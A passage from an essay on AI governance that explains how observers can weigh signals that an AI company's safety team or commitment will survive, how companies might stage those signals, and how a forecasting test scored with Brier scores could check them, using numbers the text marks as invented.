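Bad signals also change the odds. Suppose the three good signals are independent, but an assessor then reports that the team has received little of its promised compute. If that report is a quarter as common among programs that survive as among those that end, it cuts the odds of survival from 8:1 to 2:1, canceling out two of the good signals. It is therefore better to look for signals with different causes, such as compute records, a leader's tenure and a legal duty, than to collect more measures of the same budget.

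### How companies could stage a signal

A signal can become less useful once companies know that people are watching it. Suppose 60% of surviving programs and 15% of ending ones have a certain signal, which gives it a ratio of 4. Companies then learn that journalists use it and start producing it deliberately. If it now appears in 90% of surviving programs and 60% of ending ones, its ratio falls to 1.5. Starting from even odds, seeing the signal would raise the chance of survival to 60%, compared with 80% before. (These numbers are also invented.)

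A company could stage almost every signal in the table to some extent. It could divide one research project into five blog posts, give a departing leader an advisory title, or count ordinary product testing toward the compute it promised for safety work. It could announce that its safety staff had blocked a model it never seriously intended to release. It could also give assessors good access to a well-run team and very little to one that was losing its budget.

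A company will find it harder to stage a commitment to safety work if it cannot choose what to show. Assessors could pick teams at random, check their compute records for randomly chosen weeks, and interview both current and former members. Researchers could also examine decisions the company made before anyone knew they would be of interest. These checks cost more than counting papers, but to pass them dishonestly, a company would have to deceive many people or keep paying for the work, which would in effect continue the program whatever the company's motives.

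### Testing the signals

The ratings in the table rely partly on hindsight about which OpenAI teams closed. A fair test would cover every safety team that the main AI companies have publicly named in the past three years and not yet closed. It could also include promises of resources and a random sample of commitments from current safety frameworks.

They would also have to define the outcomes before making any forecasts. The following rules are one possibility.

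| Item | It counts as continuing if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | At least half its original members, or replacements for them, still do the promised work with comparable resources | Staff pages, papers, assessors' reports, answers from the company |
| Promise of resources | The company has delivered at least 90% of what was due | Assessors' reports or audited figures |
| Written commitment | The company has not weakened it and has done what it required so far | Saved texts, risk reports |

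Two people who had not seen the forecasts would judge each outcome after 12 and 24 months, so that a disputed case such as Preparedness would not depend on one person's opinion. When evidence was missing, they would record the outcome as unknown. The researchers could then calculate the results twice, counting the unknown programs first as continuing and then as ended.

Forecasters would give each program a probability of continuing. One group would see only the announcements, and another would also see the other signals. Both would compete against a base-rate forecast that gives every program of the same type the same probability. The researchers could compare them using the Brier score:

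Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the program continued and 0 if it ended. Lower scores are better. The next table shows invented results for 40 programs, of which 28 continued. Forecasters had divided the programs into a promising group and a doubtful group.

| Forecast | 20 promising programs (18 continued) | 20 doubtful programs (10 continued) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
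| Base rate | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Cautious use of signals | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Overconfident use of signals | 100% | 20% | 0.22 |

Both forecasters identify the same promising programs. The cautious one predicts more accurately than the base rate, but the overconfident one predicts less accurately because its forecasts are too extreme. An observer can therefore choose good signals and still make bad predictions by relying on them too heavily.

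The base rate would have to come from earlier data. The base rate in this example is exactly right, which is unlikely in practice because estimates of the share of OpenAI safety teams that last a year range from 54% to 92%. The 24-month forecasts would need a lower base rate.

Forty programs would probably be too few. Even if their outcomes were independent, the cautious forecaster's advantage of 0.04 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.09, so it could be due to luck. Researchers would need about 70 programs for an advantage of that size to be statistically significant, and more if one company's decisions affected several of them. They might not find 70 safety teams, but they could also track the hundreds of written commitments in the frameworks. They should report the results for teams and commitments separately, because a written policy can outlast the work it describes.

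The researchers would also have to decide how much to tell the companies. If they published the list of programs and signals at the start, companies might stage some of the signals or keep a program running until the test ended. The researchers could instead deposit the list and the forecasts with a journal or university and publish them after 24 months. This would give companies little chance to prepare, but the public would have to wait that long for the results.
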